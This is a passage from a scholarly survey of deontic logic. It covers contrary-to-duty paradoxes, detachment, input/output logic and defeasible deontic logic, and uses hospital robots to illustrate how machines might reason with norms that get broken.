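The sentences are also independent, since any one of them can be false while the other three are true. Moving w2 to the top removes the duty to go. Moving w3 to the top removes the duty to tell if he goes, and moving w4 above w2 removes the duty of silence if he stays. Making w1 the actual world makes ¬g false.

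Forrester's case needs only three worlds. In the best, Smith does not kill his mother; in the next, he kills her gently; in the worst, he kills her brutally. O(¬k/⊤) and O(m/k) are then both true. So is O(k/k), "given that Smith kills his mother, he ought to kill her", because he trivially kills her in every world where he kills her. This sounds dreadful, but it is a problem only if we can derive Ok, the unconditional obligation to kill her, from it.

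A drawback of the ranking is that a duty may disappear when we add a condition. In Chisholm's case, O(t/⊤) is true and O(t/¬g) is false. This is sometimes what we want. In McNamara and Prakken's example, I should let you use my salt shaker if you ask, but not if you ask and I know there is poison in it. Usually, though, an extra condition makes no difference. If Smith ought not to kill Jones, van der Torre and Tan want to infer that he ought not to kill him in the morning, but the ranking semantics doesn't guarantee that inference.

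One might allow an extra condition only when the agent can still fulfil the duty under it. This blocks the step from O(¬k/⊤) to O(¬k/k), since nobody can refrain from a killing that he commits, but van der Torre and Tan showed that a conflict can still be derived. If Smith ought not to kill his mother, then by closure he ought not to kill her gently. We may add the condition that he kills her, because he could still fulfil this second duty by killing her brutally. This gives O(¬m/k), which conflicts with his duty to be gentle if he kills her. Van der Torre and Tan prevent this by requiring a reasoner to add any conditions before applying closure.

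### The dilemma of detachment

Sooner or later an agent with conditional duties needs to know what it ought to do. Detachment is the step from a conditional obligation to an unconditional one, and it has two forms:

- Factual detachment: from A and O(B/A), infer OB.
- Deontic detachment: from OA and O(B/A), infer OB.

System E supports deontic detachment: if A ought to hold, and B ought to hold given A, then B ought to hold. A holds in all the best worlds, so those worlds are also among the best A-worlds, where B holds. Jones ought to go, and he ought to tell if he goes, so he ought to tell. Factual detachment fails. Jones is at home, and given that he is at home he ought not to tell, but O¬t is false because he tells in w1, which is among the best worlds.

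So while Jones stays at home with no intention of leaving, he has an unconditional obligation in system E to tell his neighbours he is coming, and none to keep silent. If he told them but did not go, he would move from the second-best world to one of the worst. Adding factual detachment would yield O¬t, but Ot would remain and the conflict would return. *Dyadic Deontic Detachment* (Loewer and Belzer, 1983) pointed out that no consistent extension of SDL can accommodate both kinds of detachment in Chisholm's case. Factual detachment also brings back Forrester's paradox, since k and O(m/k) would imply Om.

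The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox* describes two camps of logicians. Those who favour deontic detachment argue that breaking a duty doesn't release you from the duties that derive from it. If Jones must go, and must tell if he goes, his laziness cancels neither duty. Those who favour factual detachment reply that such duties describe ideal circumstances and give no guidance once things have gone wrong. They usually read a conditional obligation as an ordinary unconditional one inside a more demanding "if", such as "if Jones were not to go, it would be obligatory that he not tell". The pragmatic oddity remains under this reading, since Og and O¬t still combine.

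The gentle murderer paradox makes unrestricted factual detachment hard to accept. Suppose Smith is going to kill his mother tomorrow but could easily refrain. Factual detachment would then imply that he ought to kill her gently, though he ought not to kill her at all. But Job van Eck observed in 1982 that a conditional obligation is hard to take seriously if it can never lead to an unconditional one.

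The usual compromise is restricted factual detachment, which lets us infer OB from O(B/A) only if A is unalterable. Smith can still refrain from killing, so he has no duty to kill gently. A library book that is already late can no longer be returned on time, so the borrower owes the fine. Jones is harder to classify, because he has made up his mind but could still change it.

### Ideal and actual obligations

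José Carmo and Andrew Jones, who first proposed their logic in 1997, distinguish things that are unalterable whatever anyone decides from things that are unalterable only given what the agents have decided. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, each sense of "unalterable" yields its own kind of unconditional obligation. When O(B/A) holds, B is ideally obligatory if A is unalterable whatever anyone decides, and actually obligatory if A is unalterable only given the agents' decisions. In both cases, B and its negation must still be possible in the corresponding sense.

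Suppose Jones has firmly decided to stay at home. He has an ideal obligation to go to his neighbours and tell them he is coming, but an actual obligation not to tell them. These obligations have different operators, so axiom D doesn't make them contradictory. The pragmatic oddity doesn't arise either, because his decision means that going is no longer possible, so it is not an actual obligation.

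The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that it is unclear which kind of obligation should guide Jones's action, since he cannot satisfy both. If only ideal obligations count, deriving the actual ones has little point. If only actual obligations count, he has escaped his duty to go by deciding not to, even though he could still change his mind. I find no good answer in the logic itself, and the problem is worse for a machine, because a robot whose planner had already dropped an obligatory task would lose the duty to perform it.

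A separate objection concerns Carmo and Jones's account of conditional obligation. They specify which propositions are obligatory in each context, where a context is a set of worlds. Three of their conditions matter here:

- Narrowing: whatever is obligatory in a context remains obligatory in any narrower context where it is still possible.
- Widening: if Y is obligatory in context X, then in any wider context it is obligatory that either X fails or Y holds.
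- Relevance: only the part of a proposition that lies inside the context affects whether it is obligatory there.

Bjørn Kjos-Hanssen first reported a conflict involving narrowing in a 1996 student paper, *Models of the Chisholm set*. Carmo and Jones responded by weakening a different condition, on combining obligations. In *A conflict between some semantic conditions of Carmo and Jones* (2017), Kjos-Hanssen then gave a proof that doesn't use that condition. Let c stand for "the robot locks the drug cabinet" and r for "the ward radio is on", two unrelated sentences.

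1. c is obligatory (premise)
2. c is obligatory given c ∨ ¬r (from 1, by narrowing)
3. c ∨ r is obligatory (from 2, by widening, since c ∨ ¬r fails only when r is true and c is false)
4. c ∨ r is obligatory given ¬c (from 3, by narrowing)
5. r is obligatory given ¬c (from 4, by relevance, since without c only r can make c ∨ r true)

A robot that fails to lock the cabinet therefore ought to have the radio on. The same argument with ¬r in place of r shows that it ought to have the radio off.

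Carmo and Jones revised their system again in 2022, but *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations* (Kjos-Hanssen, 2026) proves that a milder form of the problem remains. Suppose James is taking an exam. Given that his grade is A or B, it ought to be A, and given that it is C or D, it ought to be C. By relevance, "A or C" is obligatory in both contexts, and another condition makes it obligatory when the grade can be A, B, C or D. Now suppose James can't get an A. By narrowing, "A or C" is still obligatory given B, C or D, so by relevance he ought to get a C, even though he could get a B. Hansson's ranking blocks the narrowing step, because the best remaining world is the one where James gets a B.

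Kjos-Hanssen also classified every finite model of the strongest 1997 system. Apart from two trivial types, each model has a single forbidden world, and the only obligation is to avoid it. Jones's duty to go rules out two of the four worlds in the table above, so the system cannot represent that duty there. These results all concern the conditions on conditional obligation, and they leave open whether the distinction between ideal and actual duties would work on a different basis. In 2017, Kjos-Hanssen proposed a repair that starts by picking out the ideal worlds in each context, which also produces a ranking of worlds.

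### Obligations that change with time

Loewer and Belzer's solution is to assign each obligation a time. In their version of Chisholm's story, Arabella ought to buy a train ticket to visit her grandmother. If she buys it, she ought to call to say she is coming, and if she doesn't, she ought not to call. Their system, 3-D, ranks whole histories of the world instead of single states. At each moment, Arabella ought to bring about one of the best histories still open to her.

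While she can still buy the ticket, the best open history is one where she buys it and calls, so she ought to do both. Once the last chance has passed, every history with a visit is closed, and in the best history still open she doesn't call. She had an obligation to call and now has an obligation not to. These don't contradict each other because they hold at different times, as when an editor extends a deadline. Factual and deontic detachment are both valid in 3-D under restrictions. For factual detachment, the condition must be unalterable at the time, and for deontic detachment, it must be obligatory at the time. In both cases, the condition must also include every fact that bears on the duty.

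One consequence is that anything that can no longer be changed counts as obligatory, because it holds in every history still open. Loewer and Belzer admit that this sounds odd when applied to past atrocities. They distinguish deliberating about what to do now from judging what someone did, and for judgment they add an operator that refers to what was possible at an earlier time. A robot's incident log would need this second operator, because otherwise a duty to give a dose at eight o'clock would disappear from the record once giving it became impossible.

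Dating the duties doesn't help when they hold at the same time. Smith's killing and its gentleness are simultaneous. In Chisholm's story, Jones would probably telephone before setting out, when he could still go. The clearest case is a set of cottage regulations devised by Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot. There ought to be no dog. If there is no dog, there ought to be no warning sign, but if there is a dog, there ought to be a sign. There is a dog, so the owner has a duty to put up a sign while breaking the rule against dogs, and that rule still applies once the sign is up. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy derives a contradiction from these sentences in a temporal logic that otherwise handles broken promises well. The dog's presence at this moment can't be changed, so the logic detaches a duty to have a sign, while deontic detachment yields a duty not to have one.

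Carmo and Jones's approach can represent the cottage example because it separates ideal from actual obligations. Ideally there is neither a dog nor a sign, but if the owner has decided to keep the dog, there should actually be a sign. Time-indexed obligations are better for missed deadlines, where the chance to comply has passed. Neither approach covers every case convincingly.

### Machines among broken rules

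Even a robot that takes only permissible actions, as Bringsjord and colleagues envisaged, must respond when people break rules. A nurse may leave the drug cabinet open, or a visitor may walk into the isolation room. The robot's own actions can also fail, as when it drops a syringe or arrives late because the lift has broken down. McNamara and Prakken mention similar problems in computing, including fault-tolerant systems, which need instructions for corrective action, and library databases, which must record that a book is overdue even though the rules require its return within three weeks. Benzmüller and colleagues add a smart home that must respond when it detects that it has broken data protection law.

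If such a machine reasons in SDL with the literal translation of its rules, a violation can make its formulas inconsistent. Any action is then provably permissible, so the rules no longer work as a safeguard.

System E avoids the inconsistency, but a designer must choose carefully which formulas the machine acts on. A machine that acts on unconditional obligations may behave like a Jones who telephones his neighbours and stays at home. It should instead act on what is obligatory given everything it cannot change. Suppose a robot must deliver a drug by eight and must alert the ward if it won't. If the lift breaks down at five to eight and there is no other route, the robot cannot deliver the drug on time and should send the alert. If it has only scheduled another task for that time, it should cancel the task and deliver the drug.

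The designer therefore has to specify which facts the robot should treat as unalterable. These should not include the robot's own plans, or it could escape its duties by planning to neglect them. Other people's choices are less clear. A robot can't close a door that a nurse is holding open, but it may be able to ask her to let go. The same question arises in other forms in rule-based systems. Input/output logic filters out obligations that are inconsistent with the given facts, and some defeasible logics give each duty a chain of compensations for breaking it.

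## Norms as explicit rules instead of ideal worlds

In the logics of the last two sections, "Jones ought to go" is true or false at a possible world. Many philosophers object that norms cannot be true or false. People can obey or ignore the order "Shut the door", but nobody can check whether it is true. Input/output logic, a response to this objection, represents a code of norms as a list of rules and computes which obligations the facts trigger, without using ideal worlds.

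### Jørgensen's dilemma

In the late 1930s the Danish philosopher Jørgen Jørgensen saw that the objection threatens all reasoning about norms. Logicians define validity in terms of truth, so commands, which are neither true nor false, cannot be premises or conclusions, yet people seem to reason with them. Hilpinen (2006), in *Norms, Normative Utterances, and Normative Propositions*, quotes one of Jørgensen's examples: if you must love your neighbour as yourself, and you must love yourself, it seems inescapable that you must love your neighbour.

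One response is to define validity by a property that commands do have. In 1939 Albert Hofstadter and J. C. C. McKinsey chose satisfaction, where a command is satisfied if what it commands is the case. Jørgensen preferred to pair each command with a statement, such as "Risto, close the door!" with "Risto closes the door". One command then follows from another if its statement follows from the other's. Both proposals let us infer "Mail the letter or burn it" from "Mail the letter", the step Ross rejected in 1941.

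Jørgensen also considered pairing the command with "Somebody is commanding that Risto close the door", which is true or false but does not command anything. Later logicians developed this into a distinction between norms and norm-propositions. Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin, as cited in Åqvist (2008), define a norm as a prescription and a norm-proposition as information about what some authority has made obligatory, permitted or forbidden. For example, "Motor vehicles must use the right-hand side of the road" is a norm when a legislature enacts it and a norm-proposition when it appears in a guidebook.

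Alchourrón and Bulygin argued that norms and norm-propositions, which are statements about what a code requires, need different logics. A legislature can enact incompatible norms, so "the code requires p" and "the code requires ¬p" may both be true, and a logic of norm-propositions should have no counterpart to axiom D. Hilpinen thinks one logic serves for both, because a legislature enacting a norm and a guidebook reporting it express the same content, which the legislature makes true by uttering it.

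Alchourrón and Bulygin's separation is more useful for a machine. A hospital robot has to work out what the hospital's rules require; it doesn't issue them. If two rules conflict, the robot must be able to report the conflict without concluding that everything is obligatory.

### Norms as pairs

*What is Input/Output Logic?* (Makinson and van der Torre, 2007) represents a conditional norm as an ordered pair (a, x), where a is a condition and x is what the norm requires when a holds. A pair is not a formula, so we cannot negate it or join it to another pair with "and". A code, G, is a set of these pairs that takes facts as input and gives obligations as output. Logic serves only as a "secretarial assistant" that prepares the facts before they go in and unpacks the results.

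The basic operation is called simple-minded output. Write Cn(A) for everything that follows logically from a set of sentences A. Given a set of facts A:

1. Add everything that follows from the facts, which gives Cn(A).
2. Collect the x of every pair in G whose condition is in Cn(A).
3. Add everything that follows from the sentences collected.

In symbols, out₁(G, A) = Cn(G(Cn(A))). Three rules for deriving new pairs give the same results as this formula. The first strengthens the condition, going from (a, x) to (b, x) if b implies a. The second combines (a, x) and (a, y) into (a, x & y). The third weakens the requirement, going from (a, x) to (a, y) if x implies y.

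Suppose a ward robot has two norms. If a patient has fallen (a), it must call a nurse (x), and if it calls a nurse, it must log the call (y). So G contains (a, x) and (x, y). If the only fact is a, the first norm applies and makes x obligatory. The second does not apply, because a fall does not imply that the robot has called a nurse. Simple-minded output therefore contains only x and its logical consequences.

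Reusable output lets obligations trigger further norms. It adds the rule that we may infer (a, y) from (a, x) and (a & x, y). In the example, we strengthen the condition of (x, y) to get (a & x, y), and the new rule then gives (a, y). So the robot ought to call a nurse and log the call. Jørgensen's example works the same way if we write its premises as (s, n), "if you love yourself, love your neighbour", and (⊤, s), "love yourself".

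Neither operation makes the input *a* obligatory, so input/output logic never derives a duty to fall from the fact that a patient has fallen. In system E, by contrast, anything is obligatory given itself.

Basic output adds reasoning by cases. Suppose a robot's records show only that a patient has had a fall or a seizure, and its rules require it to call a nurse after either. Simple-minded output gives no obligation, because neither condition follows from "a fall or a seizure". Basic output considers every complete way of filling in the facts and keeps what is obligatory in all of them, so the robot must call. A fourth operation, reusable basic output, combines reasoning by cases with the reuse of outputs as inputs.

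Makinson and van der Torre also define versions that copy the facts into the output. Doing this to basic output collapses it into classical logic, with each norm (a, x) treated as the plain conditional a → x. The difference between what ought to happen and what does happen then disappears, much as it did in Mally's system.

The choice between simple-minded and reusable output matters in practice. Reusable output is a form of deontic detachment, so it gives the ward robot a duty to log a call that it has not yet made, and a robot that carried out its duties in the wrong order would falsify the record. Simple-minded output avoids this because the duty to log arises only once the call has been made. But if a surgeon must operate, and anyone who operates must sterilise the instruments first, simple-minded output produces the duty to sterilise only after the operation, when it is too late.

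### When the facts break a rule

Makinson and van der Torre test their logic on a variant of Prakken and Sergot's cottage example. The rules allow neither a fence nor a dog at the cottage, but an owner who keeps a dog anyway has to put up a fence and a warning sign. With f for the fence, d for the dog and w for the sign, the norms are (⊤, ¬(f ∨ d)) and (d, f & w). In the case they consider, the cottage has a dog.

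Both norms apply, so simple-minded output contains f, w, ¬d and ¬f. The owner must have a fence and must not have one, so every sentence becomes obligatory. Dropping the rule that lets us strengthen conditions would fix this, because that rule extends the ban on fences to the case with a dog. Makinson and van der Torre think this is too drastic, since the rule is often right.

Constrained output instead sets norms aside. It selects the subsets of the code whose output is consistent with the facts and keeps only the maximal ones, where adding any other norm from the code would break that consistency.

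| Norms kept | Output when there is a dog | Consistent with the dog? |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Tautologies only | Yes |
| (⊤, ¬(f ∨ d)) | No fence and no dog | No |
| (d, f & w) | A fence and a sign | Yes |
| Both | Every sentence | No |

The only maximal set contains the second norm, so the owner must put up a fence and a sign. In Chisholm's case, the same method sets aside the duty to go and keeps the duty not to tell. A norm that is set aside stays in the code, so a program can still record the violation by looking for norms whose condition is true and whose requirement is false.

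The result depends on how the norms are written. If we split the first norm into "no fence", (⊤, ¬f), and "no dog", (⊤, ¬d), there are two maximal sets, one requiring no fence and the other requiring a fence and a sign. A designer could let the machine choose either set or, more cautiously, accept only what both outputs contain. That amounts to "no fence, or a sign", which an owner with no fence already satisfies.

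Makinson and van der Torre leave open whether this dependence on wording is desirable. It may suit a legislator who enacts two separate bans and wants one to survive when the other is broken. For machines it is mostly a flaw, since two programmers could encode the same sentence from a hospital manual and produce robots that behave differently. Leaving rules whole also means that if the joint ban on fences and dogs is the only norm, an owner who gets a dog is free to build a fence too. Splitting every rule into its smallest parts would prevent this, but Makinson and van der Torre remark that it "looks suspiciously like hacking".

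They also doubt whether the output must always fit the facts. If the second norm required only a sign, the full output would be "no fence, no dog, and a sign", which is consistent in itself. We should drop "no dog" if the dog has to stay, but keep it if the owner could still give the dog away.

Newer versions build a consistency check into the derivation rules, so a reasoner may combine two obligations only if they are compatible. Olszewski, Parent and van der Torre (2023) point out in *Permissive and regulative norms in deontic logic* that this fails if the reasoner may also weaken what is required. Suppose the office robot ought to mail the letter and also ought not to mail it. The check stops the robot from combining these obligations, but the robot can still weaken the first to "mail the letter or burn it". This is compatible with not mailing the letter, and combining the two implies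 that the robot ought to burn the letter. The more recent systems therefore give up weakening, which also leads to Ross's paradox.

### Permission when no rule applies

Weak permission is the absence of a prohibition. In input/output logic, x is weakly permitted given a if ¬x is not in the output for a. Strong permission requires a norm that grants it, explicitly or by implication. The action logics mentioned earlier use "strong permission" more narrowly. Ryding (1982) recounts that von Wright denied that weak permissions are norms, because every legislator leaves many acts unregulated.

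To represent strong permission we need a second list of pairs, P, for the permissions that the code states. Makinson and van der Torre distinguish two ways to derive further permissions from P. One, forward permission, treats a stated permission as if it were an obligation, adds it to G and computes the output. Suppose a robot may enter the storeroom at night, and whoever enters must log the entry. If we treat entering as obligatory, logging becomes obligatory too, so the robot may log its entry. We can add only one permission at a time, because a robot that may use either of two chargers might not be allowed to occupy both.

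Backward permission protects an act from future prohibitions. If the hospital banned logging at night, its rules would together ban entering the storeroom at night, which it has expressly permitted. Logging at night is therefore permitted, because the hospital cannot forbid it without contradicting itself. Backward permission is suited to drafting new rules, and forward permission to deciding what to do.

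New facts affect weak and forward permissions differently. In unconstrained output, extra facts can only add obligations, so they can only remove weak permissions. A robot that doesn't know about a patient's allergy, for example, will find that the drug is weakly permitted. Forward permissions remain in force whatever facts are added, so permission to use the lift still holds when the lift is on fire, unless the code provides for exceptions.

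The choice between weak and strong permission matters most when a machine's rules don't cover a situation. Sileno and Zurek (2026), in *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs*, describe two possible defaults: a permissive one, which accepts every action that is not forbidden, and a restrictive one, which accepts only actions that the rules explicitly permit or require.

Suppose a delivery robot finds a visitor's bag blocking a corridor, and no rule mentions bags. Under the permissive default, the robot may push the bag aside, even if it contains something fragile. Under the restrictive default, the robot must leave the bag alone, even if it is delivering an urgently needed drug, and it isn't allowed to wait either unless a rule permits waiting. Sileno and Zurek interpret a situation with no acceptable action as an unresolved conflict between norms, but under a restrictive default such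 a situation can also arise because nobody wrote a rule for it.

Bringsjord and colleagues' robot needs a proof that an action is permissible and otherwise calls its overseers, so in effect it has a restrictive default. A permissive default may let a machine do harm when its code omits a prohibition, whereas a restrictive default makes it stop and ask when the code omits a permission. That favours the restrictive default for giving drugs, where a delay is usually less dangerous than the wrong injection. A restrictive default would be unworkable for moving around a building, because nobody can list every permissible movement. A designer can set different defaults for different kinds of action, but must then decide whether pushing a visitor's bag counts as movement or as handling property.

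### What explicit rules gain and lose

Explicit norms are easy to list and amend. To repeal a rule, a programmer deletes a pair and recomputes the output, whereas in Hansson's semantics the programmer would have to rank the worlds again. One can also explain an obligation by citing the norms behind it and the derivation from them, as Olszewski and colleagues note. A code written as SDL formulas can also be listed and amended, but SDL, unlike constrained output, has no procedure for setting aside a formula that the facts violate and reasoning with the rest.

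It is harder to explain why something is not obligatory. In SDL, we can show that the robot isn't obliged to take the lift by describing an ideal world in which it doesn't. Input/output logic has no such counter-models. We can compute the whole output and show that taking the lift isn't in it, or cite a permission not to take it, but neither is as simple as describing a single world.

The language of input/output logic is also less expressive than that of SDL. Because the parts of a pair are ordinary sentences without O or P, we cannot write a norm whose condition is itself an obligation, such as "if a nurse is obliged to stay with a patient, bring her the equipment". SDL allows this, and Benzmüller and colleagues add that it combines easily with operators for time, knowledge and action. Their method runs deontic logics on general-purpose theorem provers by encoding truth conditions. Input/output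 logic has no truth conditions, and they report only first experiments with simple-minded and basic output. Steen (2020) instead designed procedures specifically for input/output logics and built a proof-of-concept program. Given a set of norms and a situation, the procedures decide whether something is obligatory.

Input/output logic remains closer to modal logic than its underlying philosophy suggests. *Input/output logics* (2000), which introduced the four operations, also characterised them using modal operators. Norms have no truth values, but the statement "x is in the output of this code, given a" is true or false, so a machine that computes outputs is establishing norm-propositions.

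## Exceptions and conflicts between norms

Constrained output can set aside a norm that the facts violate, but it cannot record that one norm matters more than another. Most human codes rank their norms to some extent. Traffic law puts a police officer's signal above a red light, and a hospital may let staff break a privacy rule to save a life. Defeasible logics suit such codes. The conclusion of a defeasible rule holds unless a stronger rule or an exception defeats it.

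### Exception, override and violation

Suppose a hospital forbids robots to enter the isolation room, and the door log shows that a robot went in. If the rule exempts cleaning robots and this was one, the rule never applied to it, so the case is an exception. If the robot was taking a defibrillator to a patient who had collapsed inside, the rule did apply, but a weightier duty overrode it. Otherwise the robot violated the rule. The log entry is the same in all three cases, but the hospital should respond differently. It need not act on the cleaning robot, but it should disinfect the second robot and record why it went in, and check the third for a fault.

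Van der Torre and Tan draw a similar division in a logic of prima facie obligations, where an obligation may be overridden by another, conflict with another, or be violated. The term "prima facie duty" comes from the British philosopher W. D. Ross (not the Alf Ross of the letter paradox), whose 1939 work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the landmark in ethical theory on this subject. A prima facie duty, such as the duty to keep a promise, binds you unless a weightier duty opposes it. When such duties conflict, what you ought to do all things considered depends on which is weightiest. The parent who misses lunch with a friend to take a choking child to hospital acts rightly but still owes the friend an explanation. If the two had agreed to meet only if it stayed dry, and it rained, the parent would owe nothing.

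Logics that rank possible worlds tend to treat exceptions as violations. Parent (2026), in *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)*, discusses an example from John Horty. You ought not to eat with your fingers, but if the dish is asparagus, you ought to. In Hansson's semantics, the first norm means that nobody eats with their fingers in the best worlds. The second means that people do so in the best of the worlds where the dish is asparagus. The dish is therefore not asparagus in any of the best worlds overall, which implies that it ought not to be asparagus. Parent calls this the fallacy of the prohibited exception.

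Parent's definition separates the asparagus case from that of the gentle murderer. A second norm overrides a first when three conditions hold:

1. Nobody can do what both norms require.
2. The second norm has the more specific condition.
3. What the first norm requires is compatible with the second norm's condition.

The third condition holds in the asparagus case because you can still keep your fingers clean when the dish is asparagus, so the asparagus norm overrides the general one. The condition fails for "if you kill, kill gently" because you can't kill and also refrain from killing, so the ban on killing stays in force. Parent uses the word "override", but the test relies on specificity rather than weight, so it fits exceptions better than it fits Ross's outweighed duties.

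Suppose one norm forbids eating with the fingers and another requires eating asparagus that way. Some logics can accommodate the asparagus norm only by dropping the general ban, so they can no longer identify violations of it at ordinary meals. Parent instead ranks worlds in two ways, by how good they are and by how normal they are. A world where asparagus is served can then be less normal without being worse, and a diner who follows the asparagus norm doesn't count as violating the general one.

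### Why classical logic fails

In classical logic, a new premise never removes a conclusion. Let p mean that a vehicle proceeds. If the premises include "if the light is red, O¬p" and "the light is red", then O¬p follows even if a police officer waves the vehicle through. The programmer must therefore write every exception into the condition of the rule. *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs* (Horner, Mateis and colleagues, 2025) formalises an Australian telecommunications code that forbids a company to close a customer's complaint, but permits it if the customer consents or if the company has complied with any one of three other clauses. A classical version of the ban must list all four exceptions, and adding a fifth means rewriting it.

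If the programmer forgets the officer and adds a separate rule that a signal obliges the vehicle to proceed, the system derives both Op and O¬p. Like the obligations created by the two promises to Jones and Smith, these are contradictory under axiom D. Without the axiom, they lead to deontic explosion, in which everything is obligatory. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, SDL also can't distinguish two conflicting obligations from a single obligation to do the impossible, although only the first is common in human life.

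Bas van Fraassen found in 1973 that conflicting obligations can still imply any obligation, even if a reasoner combines only compatible ones. As the contradictory orders about the letter showed, the reasoner can weaken one obligation and then combine it with the other. Banning these two kinds of step would also block good arguments. For example, "honour your father or your mother" and "do not honour your mother" together imply that you should honour your father, and the proof combines the two commands and then weakens the result. Van der Torre and Tan therefore require a reasoner to finish combining obligations before it starts weakening them. This preserves the argument about parents and blocks the explosion, which needs the opposite order.

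*Handling irresolvable conflicts in the Semantic Web* (2024) reports three requirements that Lou Goble set for logics that tolerate conflict. Conflicting obligations must be consistent, they must not make everything obligatory, and the logic must account for why ordinary arguments about duties seem valid. The third requirement makes the task hard, since a logic that allowed almost no inferences would easily meet the first two. Even a logic that meets all three may leave the vehicle with two contradictory obligations and no way to choose between them.

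### Defeasible deontic logic

Defeasible logic settles conflicts by comparing rules. Antoniou, Billington and colleagues, in *Representation Results for Defeasible Logic*, describe its five ingredients:

- Facts are statements that the system treats as indisputable, such as "the light is red".
- Strict rules have no exceptions: if the premises are indisputable, so is the conclusion. "Ambulances are vehicles" is a strict rule.
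- Defeasible rules give way to contrary evidence. "A vehicle at a red light must not proceed" is one.
- Defeaters can block a conclusion but never establish one. "A heavy animal might not be able to fly" stops us from concluding that a heavy bird flies, without showing that it can't.
- The superiority relation specifies which of two rules with opposite conclusions prevails.

Defeasible deontic logic adds obligation and permission to defeasible logic. *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2012) presents a version that leaves out strict rules for simplicity. In this version, each defeasible rule yields either an obligation or an explicit permission. An obligation to do something conflicts with an obligation or a permission not to do it. Two permissions never conflict, because a person may be free both to act and to refrain.

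To prove that q is obligatory, the reasoner first checks whether the facts already include Oq, in which case the proof is complete. If they don't, it proceeds as follows:

1. Check that the facts do not rule out the obligation, for example by including O¬q or P¬q.
2. Find an applicable obligation rule for q, meaning one whose conditions are all facts or obligations and permissions that the reasoner has already established.
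3. List every rule for ¬q, including any defeaters.
4. For each rule on the list, show either that it is inapplicable or that an applicable rule for q is superior to it. If the opposing rule is a permission or a defeater, the superior rule must be an obligation rule.

Suppose the light is red and an officer is signalling the vehicle to proceed. There are two rules:

- r1: if the light is red, it is obligatory not to proceed.
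- r2: if an officer signals, it is obligatory to proceed.

The programmer declares r2 superior to r1. The reasoner can then prove Op because r2 is applicable, given that the signal is a fact, and is superior to the only opposing rule, r1, which is also applicable because the light is red. The vehicle must therefore proceed. The reasoner can also refute O¬p because r2 opposes it and r1, the only rule supporting it, is not superior to r2.

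If we delete the superiority, the attempt to prove Op fails at step 4, since r1 is applicable and nothing defeats it. The attempt to prove O¬p fails in the same way because of r2. The logic refutes both obligations, so proceeding and not proceeding are both weakly permitted. The table shows the results of varying the superiority or turning r2 into a permission.

| What the officer's signal does | Which rule is superior | Verdict |
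|---|---|---|
| Obliges the vehicle to proceed | r2 (signal) | It must proceed |
| Obliges the vehicle to proceed | r1 (red light) | It must not proceed |
| Obliges the vehicle to proceed | Neither | No obligation either way |
| Permits the vehicle to proceed | r2 (signal) | It has explicit permission to proceed |
| Permits the vehicle to proceed | Neither | No ban on proceeding, but no explicit permission either |

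The result in the third row is risky for a vehicle that may do whatever its rules don't forbid. The vehicle could drive through a red light merely because someone forgot to rank two rules. The verdict would be the same if no rule mentioned red lights or officers, so a program must check which rules were applicable, not only the conclusions, to distinguish a conflict from a gap.

When several rules support each side of a conflict, they compete as teams. Antoniou and colleagues use the platypus as an example. Being a monotreme and having fur are reasons to classify it as a mammal, while laying eggs and having a bill are reasons not to. If the monotreme rule is superior to the egg rule and the fur rule is superior to the bill rule, the platypus is a mammal. Each of the superior rules defeats only one opposing rule, but together they defeat both.

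Governatori and colleagues prove that the logic never makes an act both obligatory and forbidden, provided that the facts are consistent and the superiority relation contains no cycles. Explosion doesn't occur either, because each conclusion concerns a single sentence or its negation, and no rule of the logic combines or weakens obligations. But, as with neighbourhood semantics, somebody must write by hand the prohibitions that closure would have supplied. In *Deontic Closure and Conflict in Legal Reasoning*, Governatori and Mullins ask whether legal reasoning needs closure, and whether two conflicting norms should ever give rise to a permission.

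### Compensation chains and computational cost

Many contracts state what a party owes if it breaks a duty. Governatori and colleagues write a ⊗ b to mean that a is obligatory and that, if someone breaks this obligation, b becomes obligatory. Suppose a customer must pay an invoice within seven days, failing that must pay 5% interest, and failing that must pay 10% interest:

invoice ⇒ pay within 7 days ⊗ pay 5% interest ⊗ pay 10% interest

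The reasoner can derive the third duty only if it has established that the first two were obligatory and that the customer broke both. A customer who then pays the full amount with 10% interest has complied with the contract, though to a lower degree than one who paid on time. If the programmer had written three separate rules, the same customer would have violated two. The reasoner can still derive the original duty after the breach, so the record still shows what the customer should have done.

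Governatori and colleagues apply the same notation to a 2009 Australian law that forbids people to engage in credit activities without a licence, with a penalty of 2,000 civil penalty units. I think the notation doesn't suit this law. Interest compensates a supplier for late payment, but a fine doesn't make unlicensed lending an acceptable alternative. A machine that treated any completed chain as compliance might lend without a licence and plan to pay the fine.

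Another problem is that the formal definition counts a duty as broken unless the facts state that someone has fulfilled it. A customer who has paid still owes interest if the office loses the record of the payment. The effect is worse for prohibitions, because databases seldom record what people refrain from doing. Taken literally, the credit rule penalizes every unlicensed person whom the facts do not describe as refraining from credit activities.

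Governatori and colleagues give an algorithm for the logic that finds every obligation and permission in time proportional to the size of the theory, measured as the number of rules plus the number of times sentences occur in them. Maher's *Propositional Defeasible Logic has Linear Complexity* proves the corresponding result for defeasible logic without obligations, and Antoniou and colleagues mention an implementation, Deimos, that can handle hundreds of thousands of rules. By contrast, deciding whether a set of formulas in ordinary propositional logic is consistent is NP-complete, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for it.

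These results apply to rules without variables. The system must copy a rule about "any patient" for each patient, and a rule about pairs of patients on a ward of thirty may need 900 copies. Maher notes that conclusions in the full first-order logic are only recursively enumerable, which means a program can eventually confirm any conclusion that follows but may run forever on one that doesn't.

### Reasons as ranked defaults

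Horty begins with reasons instead of rules. In his theory, a default is a rule by which one thing counts in favour of another. For example, a patient's fall counts in favour of calling a nurse. *Reasons as Defaults*, a review of Horty's 2012 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, describes reasons as the premises of the defaults that a reasoner uses. A theory consists of facts, a set of defaults and a priority ordering on them.

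The facts trigger some of the defaults. A triggered default is defeated if a stronger triggered default supports the opposite conclusion. The reasoner then looks for an extension, a stable set of conclusions reached by accepting defaults that are triggered, undefeated and compatible with the other accepted defaults. If the officer's signal has priority over the red light, there is one extension, in which the vehicle proceeds. If neither has priority, there are two extensions, one in which the vehicle proceeds and one in which it stops.

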